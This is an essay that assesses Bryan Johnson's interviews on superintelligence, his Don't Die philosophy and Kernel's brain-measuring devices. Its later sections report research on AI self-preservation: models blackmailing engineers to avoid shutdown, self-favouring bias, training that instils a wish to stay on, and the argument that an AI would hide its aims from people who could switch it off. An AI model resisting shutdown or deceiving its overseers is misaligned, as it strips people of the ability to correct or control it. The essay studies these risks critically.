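# Bryan Johnson's interviews on AI and the human future

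## Who is Bryan Johnson, and in which interviews does he talk about AI?

Bryan Johnson is an American technology entrepreneur who spends roughly $2 million a year trying to slow the ageing of his own body. He made his money by selling the payment processor Braintree to PayPal. He founded the company in 2007 and sold it in 2013 for $800 million, according to the notes to The Diary of CEO's podcast episode about him, *The Man That’s Ageing Backwards* (2023). He then put $100 million into the OS Fund, a venture capital fund for genomics, synthetic biology and complex systems, and in 2016 he founded Kernel, which makes hardware to measure brain activity. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Polsky Center, he said he felt "responsible for the year 2500", and he still likes to judge the present by how people several centuries from now might see it.

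In 2021 he started Blueprint, the health regimen that made him famous. He and a team of doctors measure his organs, compare the readings with published research and draw up a protocol for what and when he eats and when he goes to bed, which he follows whether or not he feels like it. A company grew out of the regimen and raised $60 million. It took the name Immortals in June 2026, although Mills (2026), in *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70*, still lists two businesses: Blueprint, which sells supplements and olive oil, and Immortals, which sells personal longevity care for $75,000 to $1 million a year. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Johnson wrote on X that running the Blueprint business kept him from "the single thing I'm consumed with", how the human race survives superintelligence. That November he said on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in the episode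 *Bryan Johnson* (2025), that AI was the entire reason for what he was doing.

### Superintelligence, alignment and Don't Die

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Johnson seldom defines it more precisely, and he avoids predicting when it will arrive. On the venture capital podcast 20VC, in *Bryan Johnson on Why Humans Are No Longer Qualified* (2024), he said that we are "baby steps away" from it. A few minutes later he said that a listener can't tell which experts are right about whether it will arrive in one year, ten, twenty or never. These two remarks don't fit together very well. He gets around this by saying that machine intelligence will improve on some timescale, and that this is enough to act on.

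Johnson uses the word "alignment" much more broadly than AI researchers do, which is likely to mislead readers who come to him from that field. Researchers use it for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. This is hard partly because the people who train a system can only reward what they can measure, and the system may learn to pursue the measure instead of the goal. On 20VC, Johnson described a future of "computational goal alignment among all intelligence", meaning that people, machines and the planet would all work towards the same end. He extends the idea to the cells of his own body. When he calls alignment the great task of the century, he is mostly talking about agreement on a goal, and much less about the engineering that would make a machine keep to it.

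Don't Die is his name for the philosophy and movement that supply this goal. It makes continued existence the first aim of individuals, the species and AI, ahead of profit, status or power. He usually states it as four rules. *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again* (Thompson Payton, 2023) gives the July 2023 version: stay alive, never kill one another, keep the planet intact, and "don't underestimate aligning with AI". By March 2024 he had changed the last rule to align AI with Don't Die, and he repeated that version in 2025. Johnson told Bankless that Don't Die is "not an effort to create immortality", though the slogan can easily sound like a plan to live forever and the Netflix documentary about him is subtitled "The Man Who Wants to Live Forever".

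### How good the record is

Only two of the main interviews, 20VC and Bankless, come with a full transcript from the show itself, and both transcripts look like raw speech recognition output. The 20VC transcript labels some of the host's lines with the name of a piece of audio equipment, gives the OS Fund as "OSTP", and leaves out words, including the subject of a sentence about an early human holding an axe. The Bankless transcript puts the start of a question about a book on death under Johnson's name and the rest under the host's. It also switches between "die" and "dye" in a passage on school lunches. Johnson probably meant "die", since he speaks elsewhere of a "die economy" that profits from bad health, but one of the hosts seems to have heard a remark about food colouring. The transcripts are still usable because the surrounding sentences nearly always make the argument clear, but a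 single odd phrase is weak evidence of what a speaker said.

The Free Press published an edited transcript of Johnson's conversation with its founder, the journalist Bari Weiss. The interview came out in January 2025, shortly after the Netflix documentary. Its best-known lines on AI, about people "creating God in the form of superintelligence", also appear in Mind Matters' *Podcast Guest Claims He Won’t Die, Says We’re Creating God With AI*, a hostile write-up that still quotes him at some length.

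No full transcript of the August 2023 episode of The Diary of a CEO, a British interview podcast, seems to be public, but two machine-made summaries are. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man That’s Ageing Backwards* (2023) lists topics and quotations. Video Highlight's *The Man Thats Ageing Backwards* summarizes the conversation in notes and is, by its own description, incomplete. In both, Johnson's main point is that not dying is the only objective for the 21st century because nobody can predict life alongside superintelligence. Their details need checking. Video Highlight has him selling Braintree at 34, but the ages printed in Fortune and Axios make him 35 or 36 in 2013, the year of the sale, so either the software or Johnson got it wrong.

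Johnson repeats himself a great deal, so quotations in a machine summary can often be checked against a later transcript. The Podcasts Distilled summary quotes him as saying he has opted into an algorithm that takes better care of him than he can himself. He used almost the same words on 20VC seven months later, so that quotation is safe to use. The same summary quotes him as saying that humans are "no longer alpha on this planet" and AI is, but neither full transcript contains a similar line. That quotation may well be accurate, but it is better treated as a report of his view than as his exact words.

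The Diary of a CEO's *This Longevity Protocol Actually Works!* (2025), released on 5 September 2025, is a 20-minute "Most Replayed Moment" cut from an earlier episode, although it looks like a new interview. It therefore isn't evidence of what Johnson thought in 2025. Its notes give the same figure of 111 pills a day as the August 2023 summaries.

Some of the interviews survive mainly as selected quotations. Thompson Payton's short article on the Fortune event seems to misrepresent Johnson at one point. Payton writes that Johnson uses "zeroth-principle thinking" as his name for superintelligence, but in the quotations below that line, a zeroth principle is an idea on the scale of germ theory or special relativity, and Johnson claims that AI will produce such ideas much faster than people have.

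People who paraphrase Johnson also tend to describe Don't Die as a pursuit of immortality. Christianity Today, quoting his 2025 interview with WIRED, introduces one answer by saying that "AI immortality" must happen for humanity to survive, but in that answer Johnson says, "I'm not arguing for immortality." On 20VC, he said that we have the basic technology to "continue existence" but don't yet know how to do it. The show's newsletter summarized this as saying that we haven't achieved immortality yet.

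The most useful record for 2026 is CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on AI future*, which quotes him from a June podcast by the investment firm ARK Invest and gives the video timestamp so readers can check the wording. The same site summarises his appearance with the journalist Kara Swisher on CNN and dates it to May. That date is doubtful for the series as a whole, because WIRED's *How Tech Titans Became Obsessed With Physical Optimization* (2026) discussed the series on 24 April. The table omits Swisher's interview because the site's summary covers ageing and the survival of the species but nothing specific on AI.

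Tucker Carlson's interview with Johnson is the least well documented. Moment of Zen's *Bryan Johnson on AI, (New) Religion, and God*, a podcast episode of 13 April 2024, mentions it as recent, which gives a rough date. No transcript seems to be public.

| Date | Interview and host | Length | What it adds on AI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech, Alyson Shontell | – | The four rules, with AI in the last; "steps away from super intelligence" | Article by Thompson Payton |
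| 3 August 2023 | The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett | 2 h 4 min | Survival as the one objective; people and AI must agree on goals | Machine summaries |
| 9 November 2023 | The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett | 1 h 43 min | No AI in the list of topics | Show notes |
| 22 March 2024 | 20VC, Harry Stebbings | 52 min | Humans unfit to manage their own affairs; the view from the 25th century; machines that settle goals among people, AI and planet | Full transcript |
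| By April 2024 | Tucker Carlson | – | No wording to check | None |
| January 2025 | The Free Press, Bari Weiss | 1 h 17 min | Superintelligence as a God that people are making | Edited transcript |
| 2025 | WIRED | – | Superintelligence may extend lives so far that existence replaces wealth as the goal | Quotations in Christianity Today |
| 17 November 2025 | Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | 1 h 5 min | AI as the reason for Don't Die; people should practise it as an example to AI | Full transcript |
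| June 2026 | ARK Invest, Brett Winton, Cathie Wood and Charlie Roberts | – | Nobody can say anything intelligent about the future, so neither optimism nor pessimism is justified | Quotations in CEOInterviews |
| 8 October 2026 | The Axios Show, Madison Mills | – | AI only as a tool for reading his health data | Article by Mills |

### Who asks the questions

Most of these conversations are about health, with only a small part on AI. Podcasts Distilled divides the August 2023 episode into 19 topics. AI comes up in the sixth and not again until the sixteenth, after sleep, diet, hair and posture, and none of the site's 24 pieces of advice from the episode mentions it. The notes to The Diary of CEO's *The Anti-Ageing Expert* (2023), the November follow-up, list 21 topics, none of them AI. On 20VC, Johnson himself brought up superintelligence about 13 minutes in, while answering a question about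 how he tests new ideas. Bankless is the exception, since AI came up within the first four minutes.

The hosts in the table are investors, entrepreneurs and journalists, and none is an alignment researcher. Lex Fridman, who has a background in machine learning, interviewed Johnson earlier on his podcast, but that episode, *Bryan Johnson*, is about Kernel and its brain-measuring headsets.

Most of the hosts are friendly, but they do challenge him. Stebbings asked how Johnson could trust an algorithm built on scientific literature that keeps changing. He also asked what happens if a single nation refuses to go along with Don't Die and "presses a button", which is a serious objection to any plan that needs everyone to agree. Johnson answered by describing a network that aligns everybody's goals, which he called inevitable, and gave the weight-loss drug Ozempic as a small example of handing a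 decision over to an algorithm. Stebbings then asked whether he liked Ozempic, and they did not return to the question about a nation that refuses before moving on to the price of MRI scans.

Something similar happened on Bankless. Adams pressed Johnson quite hard on whether wanting to live so long is selfish, and on whether a society of very old people would stagnate, but the hosts did not press him on AI. Adams brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and asked whether Don't Die helps with that problem. Johnson called Yudkowsky a friend, praised his earnestness, said that nobody knows whether he is right, and moved on to how little an early human could have guessed about us. Hoffman's next question was about gene editing. Earlier, Johnson had suggested that people should live by Don't Die as an example to AI. This raises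 the question of how a machine would learn from the example and whether it would care, but Hoffman responded with a scene from *Back to the Future* and asked what the rewards of success would be.

When Johnson doesn't explain a mechanism, he may not have an explanation, or the interviewer may not have asked a follow-up question.

He also has things to sell, and he is open about his showmanship. He told Mills that his online presence is "performance art", because "no one cares" when people talk about longer lives in scientific terms. That is some reason to discount his most startling lines, which spread most widely. It is a weaker reason to doubt that he believes his underlying argument, because he keeps bringing up AI with hosts who came to ask about his diet.

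Johnson repeats the same ideas across interviews. Both full transcripts contain nearly the same comparison with *Homo erectus*, axe in hand. He talks about the 25th century in August 2023, in March 2024, in Terra API Podcast's *Bryan Johnson* (a live talk to 300 start-up founders in October 2024), and on The Axios Show in 2026. The repetition is good evidence that he has held these ideas for years, but it doesn't add separate arguments for them. A reader of the 20VC and Bankless transcripts has met most of what he has to say about AI.

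## Why does he say that "Don't Die" should be humanity's goal as AI advances?

Johnson gives his argument in pieces, usually while he is answering a question about something else. Put together from 20VC and Bankless, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machine intelligence will keep improving on some timescale. When a friend gave Johnson reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, he granted that they were good reasons and asked the friend to think in centuries instead.
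2. We cannot foresee what it will do to us. Ask a *Homo erectus* with an axe in his hand about the future of the species, and he will predict more foraging and more war. He can't mention atoms, radio waves or a little white pill that cures an infection, because he has no concepts for them. Johnson thinks that we stand in the same position towards AI.
3. We know something about the present and can make some general guesses about the distant future, but the years between are "fog". Johnson therefore judges a present choice by how people of the 25th century might see it. They will probably use energy better and have far more computing power, and he expects them to see our self-destructive habits much as we see the habits of cavemen.
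4. Nobody wants to die right now. Johnson calls this the one want that every person shares, and says that don't die is "the most played game in existence".
5. While death was inevitable, people could live by any philosophy they liked. Technology may now let us go on living, and it may also destroy us. Since we can't know what we will value later, survival is the one goal we can defend today.

He turns the conclusion into his four-part rule: keep yourself alive, don't kill other people, spare the planet, and "align AI with don't die". He admits that much of this is old, and told Bankless that religions have been selling ways not to die for thousands of years. He thinks the new part is that we may have the technology to avoid death, and that we are building AI that could outlast or end us.

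### Does wanting to live make existence the highest value?

Most people want to be alive tomorrow. Johnson opened the Bankless interview by listing his plans for Thursday, Friday and the weekend, and said that wanting to live forever is just the same wish again each day. That is quite a good reply to people who say they would get bored. But people have other wishes too, and they often trade the wish to see tomorrow against them. Johnson himself complains about this. He described cryptocurrency traders who wake every couple of hours to check prices, and said that our society values power, status and wealth above its own existence. When Stebbings asked what scares him, he answered that he really doesn't want to die and that he shares the planet "with a bunch of people who do". If he is right, he can't justify putting survival first by appealing to what people already want, and has to argue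 that they ought to value it more than they do.

His one firm prediction has a similar weakness. He told Bankless that some shock from AI, perhaps "a Chernobyl moment", will persuade people to adopt Don't Die, and he pointed to how fast the world shut down for Covid. But by his own account, the fear of death united people for about a month before they went back to fighting about shutdowns and vaccines.

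Stebbings asked him whether life is about existence, or about fulfilment or love. Johnson replied that the question "yields no truth", because 500 years of answers would only show how the stories change. He then said that the meaning of life is continued existence, but didn't explain why his objection wouldn't apply to that answer too. On Bankless he invited the hosts to imagine an existence with nowhere to go, nothing to do and no one to become. Adams said it didn't feel like existence at all, and Hoffman said it felt like jail. Johnson took their discomfort as a sign of how tightly we hold our present beliefs. A simpler explanation is that people value existence mostly for what they can do with it.

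Johnson makes a better argument in the same interview when he says that "if you're not dead, then you have the luxury of solving these other problems". This seems right, especially when the future is unknown, because extinction is the one mistake that nobody can correct afterwards. But the argument only makes survival the first thing to secure, not the highest virtue. Someone could accept it and still risk death to stop a tyrant. It also applies much more strongly to the species than to any one person, whose death leaves humanity's options mostly open, so it is a good reason to worry about AI but a fairly weak reason to take 111 pills a day.

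### Can we borrow the judgement of the 25th century?

The *Homo erectus* comparison conflicts with the 25th-century test. On 20VC Johnson said that people of the 25th century would call us idiots for shortening our own lives. A few minutes later he said that we know nothing about the future of our existence, including what our values will be. If an early human could not have guessed at human rights, we are badly placed to guess what our descendants will admire. Energy and computing are easier to predict because they have long trends to follow, but Johnson expects morals to become unrecognisable within 500 years.

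On Bankless, Johnson imagined people in the year 2500 looking back at the late 2020s and early 2030s as the time when humans worked out that existence is the highest virtue. But he was attributing his own conclusion to imaginary people, which doesn't support it. The thought experiment also assumes that somebody will be alive to look back, as Johnson acknowledged on 20VC when he set aside "annihilation type scenarios". So it can't help much with annihilation, the possibility that worries people most about superintelligence.

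Johnson said that the test freed him from wanting his contemporaries to like him. That could well help a person with unpopular ideas, even though the test doesn't show which of those ideas are true.

### Selfishness, freedom and rulers who never die

Adams came to the interview undecided, and his objections are the most sustained in either transcript. He was happy for humanity to survive but felt it was greedy to seek survival for himself, because the old should make room for the young. Johnson first suggested that this feeling is a social script, like the urge to return a compliment, and not true in the way physics is. This reply also undermines Johnson's own position, because if moral feelings are only scripts, so is "existence is the highest virtue."

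His second, better reply was that nobody can do this alone and that Don't Die is "probably the biggest team sport". Adams warmed to this, and said at the end that "don't die for us" suited him better than "don't die for me". The reply answers the charge that Johnson cares only about himself, but it doesn't settle who gets the treatments first (Hoffman feared a two-tier humanity) or what to do when the parts of the rule conflict, as they do for a parent who could die to save a child. In the same conversation, Johnson spoke warmly of "ultimate sacrifice" for the species, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that begins with not dying individually.

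Adams agreed that addictive food, phones and gambling leave people less free, but he thought this was an argument for a better life that still ends in death, and he asked why Johnson adds Don't Die. Johnson answered that freedom is the moral philosophy of 2025, that earlier societies did not build on it, and that later ones will put existence first. He was predicting what people will believe, but Adams had asked for a reason to believe it. Ranking existence above freedom matters in practice because Johnson already lets a fixed procedure overrule his own wishes about food and sleep, and someone who accepts that ranking has less reason to object to imposing such a procedure on others. On 20VC he said that he lets his children choose whether to follow his regimen, which is to his credit, but his four rules do not include the respect for choice behind that decision.

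Adams also raised the problem of stagnation, asking what would have happened if the people of the 1600s had gone on living with their ideas intact, and what Russia would do with a Vladimir Putin who never died. Johnson called this "a societal engineering problem" and said it was very easy compared with other problems. He said societies can set term limits or overthrow rulers. Medicine might also one day make old cells young again, and perhaps make old minds open again, though he noted that the present technique can cause cancer.

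Adams said it looked like the hardest kind of problem, and asked about a Warren Buffett who compounds his interest for thousands of years. Johnson pointed to the US estate tax and suggested taxing wealth at regular intervals instead. He also said AI might hold much of the power by then, and that he would rather face runaway wealth than be dead.

Adams had the better of this exchange. Term limits only work on rulers who obey them, and a ruler with centuries ahead of him has more to gain by breaking them. Periodic wealth taxes are sensible, but someone has to pass them over the objections of the people who have had the longest to gather influence. Johnson fell back on the argument that societies correct themselves, "even though it's been rocky" and has sometimes meant war. But a war to remove an undying ruler would break the second part of Johnson's rule.

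### Would AI follow our example?

Johnson connects all this to AI in two ways. The first, which is much stronger, is about the conditions in which people build AI. He told Bankless that you don't want to be at war, trying to dominate others, or maximising profit by getting people addicted when you bring a new kind of intelligence into the world. Many AI researchers would agree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long paper on how people might lose control of AI, similarly warns that rivalry between companies and between countries rewards risk-taking and favours more autonomous, more dangerous systems. If fewer people put profit and power first, developers would presumably have more time for safety.

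Johnson also suggests that people should set an example for AI, but he doesn't explain how AI would learn from it. He uses school lunches as an illustration, and it's not obvious why improving them would give an AI a reason to spare humanity.

One possible route is that language models learn from what people write. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then gave the models short scenarios with two choices, one of which would suit a machine with bad aims, such as avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the bad choice 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, lowered the rate to 9%. Documents about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%. On questions for which the researchers had written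 no documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%, and much of the improvement survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. These are multiple-choice answers from small models, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, but the effect is large.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think an earlier Claude had learned how AIs behave mostly from science fiction. When they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, its rate of blackmail in a test fell from 65% to 19%. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the assistant also explained its values in the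 transcripts.

Johnson cites neither experiment, and both came out after his Bankless interview. They partly support him, because they show that what people write shapes how models behave. But the documents that worked were about AIs, and neither experiment tested whether a model behaves better when the humans in its training text eat well or live peacefully. The Anthropic result also suggests that a model learns relatively little from examples of conduct that leave out the reasons for it. Johnson might do more for his cause by funding stories about well-behaved AIs than by setting an example with his own health habits.

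Filling the internet with the message that existence is the highest virtue could also backfire, because a model might apply it to its own existence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system trained to imitate human writing may absorb human goals, including self-preservation.

### Whose existence should AI protect?

"Align AI with don't die" can mean that AI should protect human life or that it should protect itself. Johnson doesn't separate these meanings, and some of his phrases cover both, such as his hope for a moral framework "where intelligence thrives together".

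His remarks on entropy seem to be more about the machine protecting itself. He uses "entropy" to mean the tendency of ordered things to run down, as when a person ages or a car wears out. He told Bankless that "the moment you become superintelligent, your only enemy is entropy of the universe". He said you would work out your "battery life", prevent whatever might end it, and only then ask what to do with your existence. The "you" could mean humanity or the machine. Either way, he is making a confident claim about the aims of a superintelligence, though he said later in the interview that he had "literally no clue" what existence will become.

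The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can predict some of what a very intelligent agent would do without knowing its goals, because a few things, including staying in existence, are useful for almost any goal. So Johnson could be right that a superintelligence would try to survive even if he knew almost nothing else.

But Bostrom's argument treats survival as a means to other goals. An agent that aims to count the grains of sand on a beach might value its own existence only as a way to keep counting. Because software can copy itself, Bostrom thought such an agent would usually care more about preserving its goals than about keeping any particular body or program running. People who can switch it off would also be a much more immediate threat to it than entropy and the end of the universe.

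This is why alignment researchers worry about self-preservation. In a classic illustration from a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a robot that only wants to play chess (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently capable one will try to prevent that, even though nobody built it to fear death. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends this reasoning. To make sure it stays on, an AI would want to stop depending on people, then to stop them from interfering, and in the extreme case to get rid of them. It would have reason to hide these aims while it was still weak.

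*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that this argument assumes an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans have many, and a truly intelligent AI would need to be just as flexible. If that is correct, there is less reason to fear the chess robot. This doesn't help Johnson's case, though, because he proposes to give everyone, including AI, one overriding goal.

Making survival the goal would probably be worse than leaving it as a means. A machine that stays on in order to be useful has some reason to accept a shutdown when the shutdown is useful. It would lose that reason if it held its own existence to be the highest virtue.

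Experiments on self-preservation in current models have had mixed results. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied replacement instead of shutdown. They showed each of 23 models the same performance figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed successor. Thirteen favoured themselves in both roles more than 40% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5% of the time. Some of this may be a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns, since the models also argued for their own installation as successors.

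*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a trial of Don't Die for machines. The researchers trained models on short answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving, because a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The models showed the same attitude when tested on 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued openly for staying on but did not refuse or deceive. That behaviour is fairly mild, but it took only a small amount of deliberate training to produce, and developers have strong reason to train for the opposite.

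An AI that protects human life is clearly the better aim, and it is probably what Johnson means most of the time, but it is hard to specify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI with the goal of reducing deadly diseases, which might eliminate all life as the surest way to do so. An instruction to keep everyone alive avoids that result, but a machine could follow it by locking people indoors. "Don't Die" would not rule this out, and Johnson has already ranked freedom below existence.

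### His answer on Yudkowsky

The hardest question about AI on Bankless concerned Yudkowsky, who, Adams said, puts the probability of disaster at about 99.9%. Adams added that Yudkowsky's moral framework is presumably "Don't Die" too. So Johnson and Yudkowsky agree about the goal, and any disagreement is about whether wanting it will help.

Johnson left the prediction open and returned to the example of *Homo erectus*, who might not have wanted to go forward if told he would become *Homo sapiens*. He suggested that we suspend our beliefs about who we are and what we want. This responds to Adams's other question, about how people could merge with machines without losing their humanity. It does not address Yudkowsky's point about what the machine will do to people who very much want to live. The comparison is also not reassuring, because *Homo erectus* is extinct.

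If nobody knows whether Yudkowsky is right, Don't Die seems to call for great caution about building superintelligence at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that superintelligent agents should not be built unless they can first be made safe. That position should be easy to accept for anyone who puts survival ahead of profit, status and power, as Don't Die does, but when Johnson spoke on Bankless, he neither endorsed it nor explained why he wouldn't.

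## What does he want people to hand over to machines, and where do brain interfaces come in?

When Stebbings asked on 20VC about climate change and nuclear weapons, Johnson answered that "the human race is no longer qualified to manage our affairs". He said he used to overeat and make bad decisions about his health, and he called a mind that harms itself this way "an inferior form of intelligence". He then said humanity also harms the planet and its own members, and that computers give us a chance to become a kind of intelligence that doesn't destroy itself.

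### What he has handed over so far

Johnson calls his protocol for food and sleep an algorithm, but he told Stebbings that it is an "analog version", with no computer inside his body making the decisions. The protocol is a set of rules, which he follows by saying no to himself.

He had worked out most of this by 2021, when he told Fridman, "I fired my mind entirely from being responsible for constructing my diet." He was tracking more than 200 biomarkers every 90 days and using the results to decide what food to buy. When Fridman asked about his feelings, Johnson said that he still takes them into account, averaged over weeks or months, but doesn't consult them when he is standing in front of a cereal box.

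In the July 2023 stage interview, which Fortune's *Bryan Johnson sold his company to PayPal for $800 million* (2023) transcribes, he described the same arrangement more grandly, saying he had put "my body in charge of me" and given his liver, heart and lungs "decision authority". But a liver can't choose a diet, so somebody has to decide what a better blood test result would be and which food might produce it. Johnson told the same audience that five anti-ageing scientists who read the same papers would design five different protocols. The authority he took away from "Evening Bryan", his name for the self who overate at night, must therefore have gone largely to his doctors.

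This weakens the claim that humans are no longer qualified. The regimen is decent evidence that people do better by following a careful rule than by making decisions while tired and hungry, but people wrote that rule. Johnson has shown that he manages his affairs quite well when he has doctors, data and time to think, even though he manages them badly late in the evening.

When Stebbings objected that the data are imperfect, Johnson conceded that the algorithm could be wrong and probably is, but said it is better than what he was doing before. His example of the alternative was a night on the sofa with crisps, cookies and ice cream until three in the morning. Simply setting a fixed bedtime and keeping no snacks at home would also be an improvement on that. It is harder to know whether the rest of the protocol helps because, according to UnHerd, nobody can tell which of his dozens of interventions,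 if any, produced his results.

Johnson can correct some mistakes quickly. He told Stebbings that he had injected a new peptide before bed two nights earlier and slept terribly, and he knew it the next morning. He was also the only person who suffered for it. A government that tried a new protocol on its economy might wait ten years to learn whether it worked, and its mistakes would often hurt people who hadn't made them.

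### The mesh

Johnson told Stebbings that he sees the future as "a computational mesh of goal alignment". He now takes measurements and follows a plan, but he expects systems inside and outside his body to eventually make the adjustments without his noticing, rather like a stock market in DNA and proteins. The same process would run in everyone else, in the planet and in AI, and all these systems would reconcile their goals faster than human minds could follow.

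He calls a person who lives this way an autonomous self, or sometimes the autonomous man. He posed as Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man* for a photograph with the second title. He predicted that algorithms will do most of what people do today and that "we are going to love it". His use of "autonomous" is odd because the word usually means self-governing, whereas he means that the body runs automatically and the person's momentary wishes no longer matter.

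His present-day example is Ozempic, which he calls an algorithm because it turns off hunger and so causes weight loss. It isn't a very good example of what he wants, because it changes what a person wants to eat, while Johnson's regimen overrides those wants. Patients who dislike the drug can also stop taking it. Nor does it reconcile one person's goals with another's, which is the hard part of the mesh.

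Johnson compares society and the planet to his own body. On The Diary of a CEO in August 2023, he argued that if he could get his 35 trillion cells to cooperate on staying alive, they would be a model for the species. According to Video Highlight's notes on the episode, he compared cooperation between people with cooperation between organs, and suggested that scientists could measure the Earth and manage it in a closed loop, as he manages himself.

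Cells cooperate for reasons that mostly don't apply to people. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, share its genes and die when the body dies, so a liver cell gains nothing lasting by harming the heart. Cancer cells do harm the rest of the body as they multiply, but they usually die with it. People have different families and beliefs, and a state can win territory in a war and outlive the state it attacked by centuries.

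The body also keeps order by killing its own cells. Billions destroy themselves every day because they are old, damaged or no longer needed, and the immune system kills many that fail to. A society that copied this would be hard to reconcile with Don't Die.

The stock market he mentions is a better model, because buyers and sellers can trade without wanting the same thing. He was closer to this idea in 2021, when he told Fridman that intelligence would become almost free to produce and that "trillions and trillions of agents" would then negotiate the terms of existence. Negotiation at least allows for disagreement. But markets depend on courts and police, and people with more money have more influence in them. Johnson has not explained who would enforce the bargains in the mesh, or how much each party's wishes would count.

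This is why his answer about the nation that refuses and "presses a button" doesn't work. Countries that joined the mesh might well become less dangerous to each other, but a country that stayed out would be as dangerous as before, and the others would have to tolerate it, pay it or force it to join. Johnson challenged Stebbings to say why the mesh is not inevitable, but even if it is, it could reach the last country decades after the first.

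Shortly before this, he had compared Don't Die to democracy, which replaced monarchs with a basic idea and left people to spend 200 years on the details. That is a fair reply to someone who wants every detail now. It answers Stebbings less well, because democracy could begin in a few countries while the rest kept their kings, but the danger Stebbings asked about remains until everyone has joined.

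Stebbings pointed out that Johnson had chosen to submit to his algorithm, and asked whether people at some point lack permission to hand over control. Johnson said that "we already do this", then spent most of the rest of his answer saying that many listeners would think he was nuts. People do follow algorithms when they drive, for example, but they can ignore the satnav.

Later in the interview, Johnson suggested a more interesting justification. Someone who decides at ten at night to get up at six can still press the snooze button in the morning. He imagines a democracy in which your present self has one vote among thousands of your future selves. This is attractive for one person, who will become those future selves and live with the consequences. But future selves can't vote, so somebody has to guess what they would want. A government that claimed to speak for future citizens could use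 the same argument to justify almost anything.

He could have used a better answer from his discussion of brain data with Fridman, where he said that individuals should always control their data, know who is using it and on what terms, and be able to delete it. If he applied that standard to the mesh, anyone could leave, which would address most of the worry about consent, and the nation with the button would have a right to refuse.

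### Kernel and its original purpose

Johnson's first response to AI was almost the opposite of this. He founded Kernel to make human minds stronger so that people could stay in charge. Neurotech Reports quotes him telling a 2016 conference that he had started the company "with the specific intent of advancing human intelligence". In IOL's *Putting computer in brain no longer science fiction*, a profile from Kernel's first months, he described human intelligence as "landlocked" compared with AI and spoke of "keeping humans front and centre". In September 2016, Kernel promised on its website a future in which "we humans maintain and expand our authorial power". That promise is hard to reconcile with his statement eight years later that humans are unqualified to run their own affairs.

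The company's first project was a chip that surgeons would implant in people with brain damage from strokes, Alzheimer's disease or concussion. The team hoped the chip would eventually improve memory and intelligence in healthy people too. Johnson also talked with Elon Musk about working together, but Musk founded Neuralink instead, which implants electrodes in the brain. Less than a year after those talks, Johnson gave up on implants. He told Fridman that he had met people who spent 15 years and at least $300 million bringing one into use, and that he really didn't want to do the same.

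The devices Kernel had built by 2021 measure the brain but do not merge it with anything. Flow is a helmet with 52 modules, each with one laser and six sensors. The lasers send light into the head, and the sensors detect the small part that scatters back. Brain activity changes the oxygen level of nearby blood, which changes how much light returns, so a computer can reconstruct patterns of activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The other device, Flux, detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Johnson compared Flow to a whole film with a blurred picture and muffled sound, Flux to the whole film in high definition, and Neuralink's implant to a very sharp image of one small circle on the screen.

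He told Fridman that it is more useful to think of brain interfaces as "a measurement system" than as a way to control things, such as a cursor, which is how most people think of them. This fits his idea of firing the mind. In an internal study with 13 colleagues, Johnson had found that his impulse control varied with his sleep, and he hoped that better brain data would show him where to stop asking his conscious mind for decisions, as he had already done with food. This was partly a change from five years earlier, in 2016, when he wanted brain interfaces to give the mind more power.

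He and Fridman also discussed how brain data might help with alignment in the sense AI researchers use. A language model (their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time) could talk to people while a device recorded their brains' responses, and it could learn manners from those reactions. Companies similarly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A brain signal might be quicker than a rating and harder to fake, but a model could still learn to say whatever produces a pleasant reaction instead of what is true.

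Hardly any of this appears in the later interviews. Johnson doesn't mention Kernel on the Fortune stage, on 20VC or on Bankless. He may have found Blueprint easier to explain, because anyone can understand trying not to age. He told Fridman that he had pitched Kernel to 228 investors and persuaded one, mainly because the others wanted to know what would make the device worth buying.

### Enhanced and unenhanced humans

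On Bankless, Hoffman brought up brain chips. He imagined that some people would stop ageing, connect their brains to AI, edit their DNA and live beside ordinary humans like gods on Mount Olympus. Johnson replied that Hoffman was applying the values of today's society (power, wealth and status) to tomorrow's tools. He called this a legitimate prediction, but doubted that we should carry those values forward.

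He may be right that the tools do not make a caste system inevitable. But the first customers will buy them while most people still have today's values, and parents who want the best for their own children could create a two-tier society without anyone being especially greedy.

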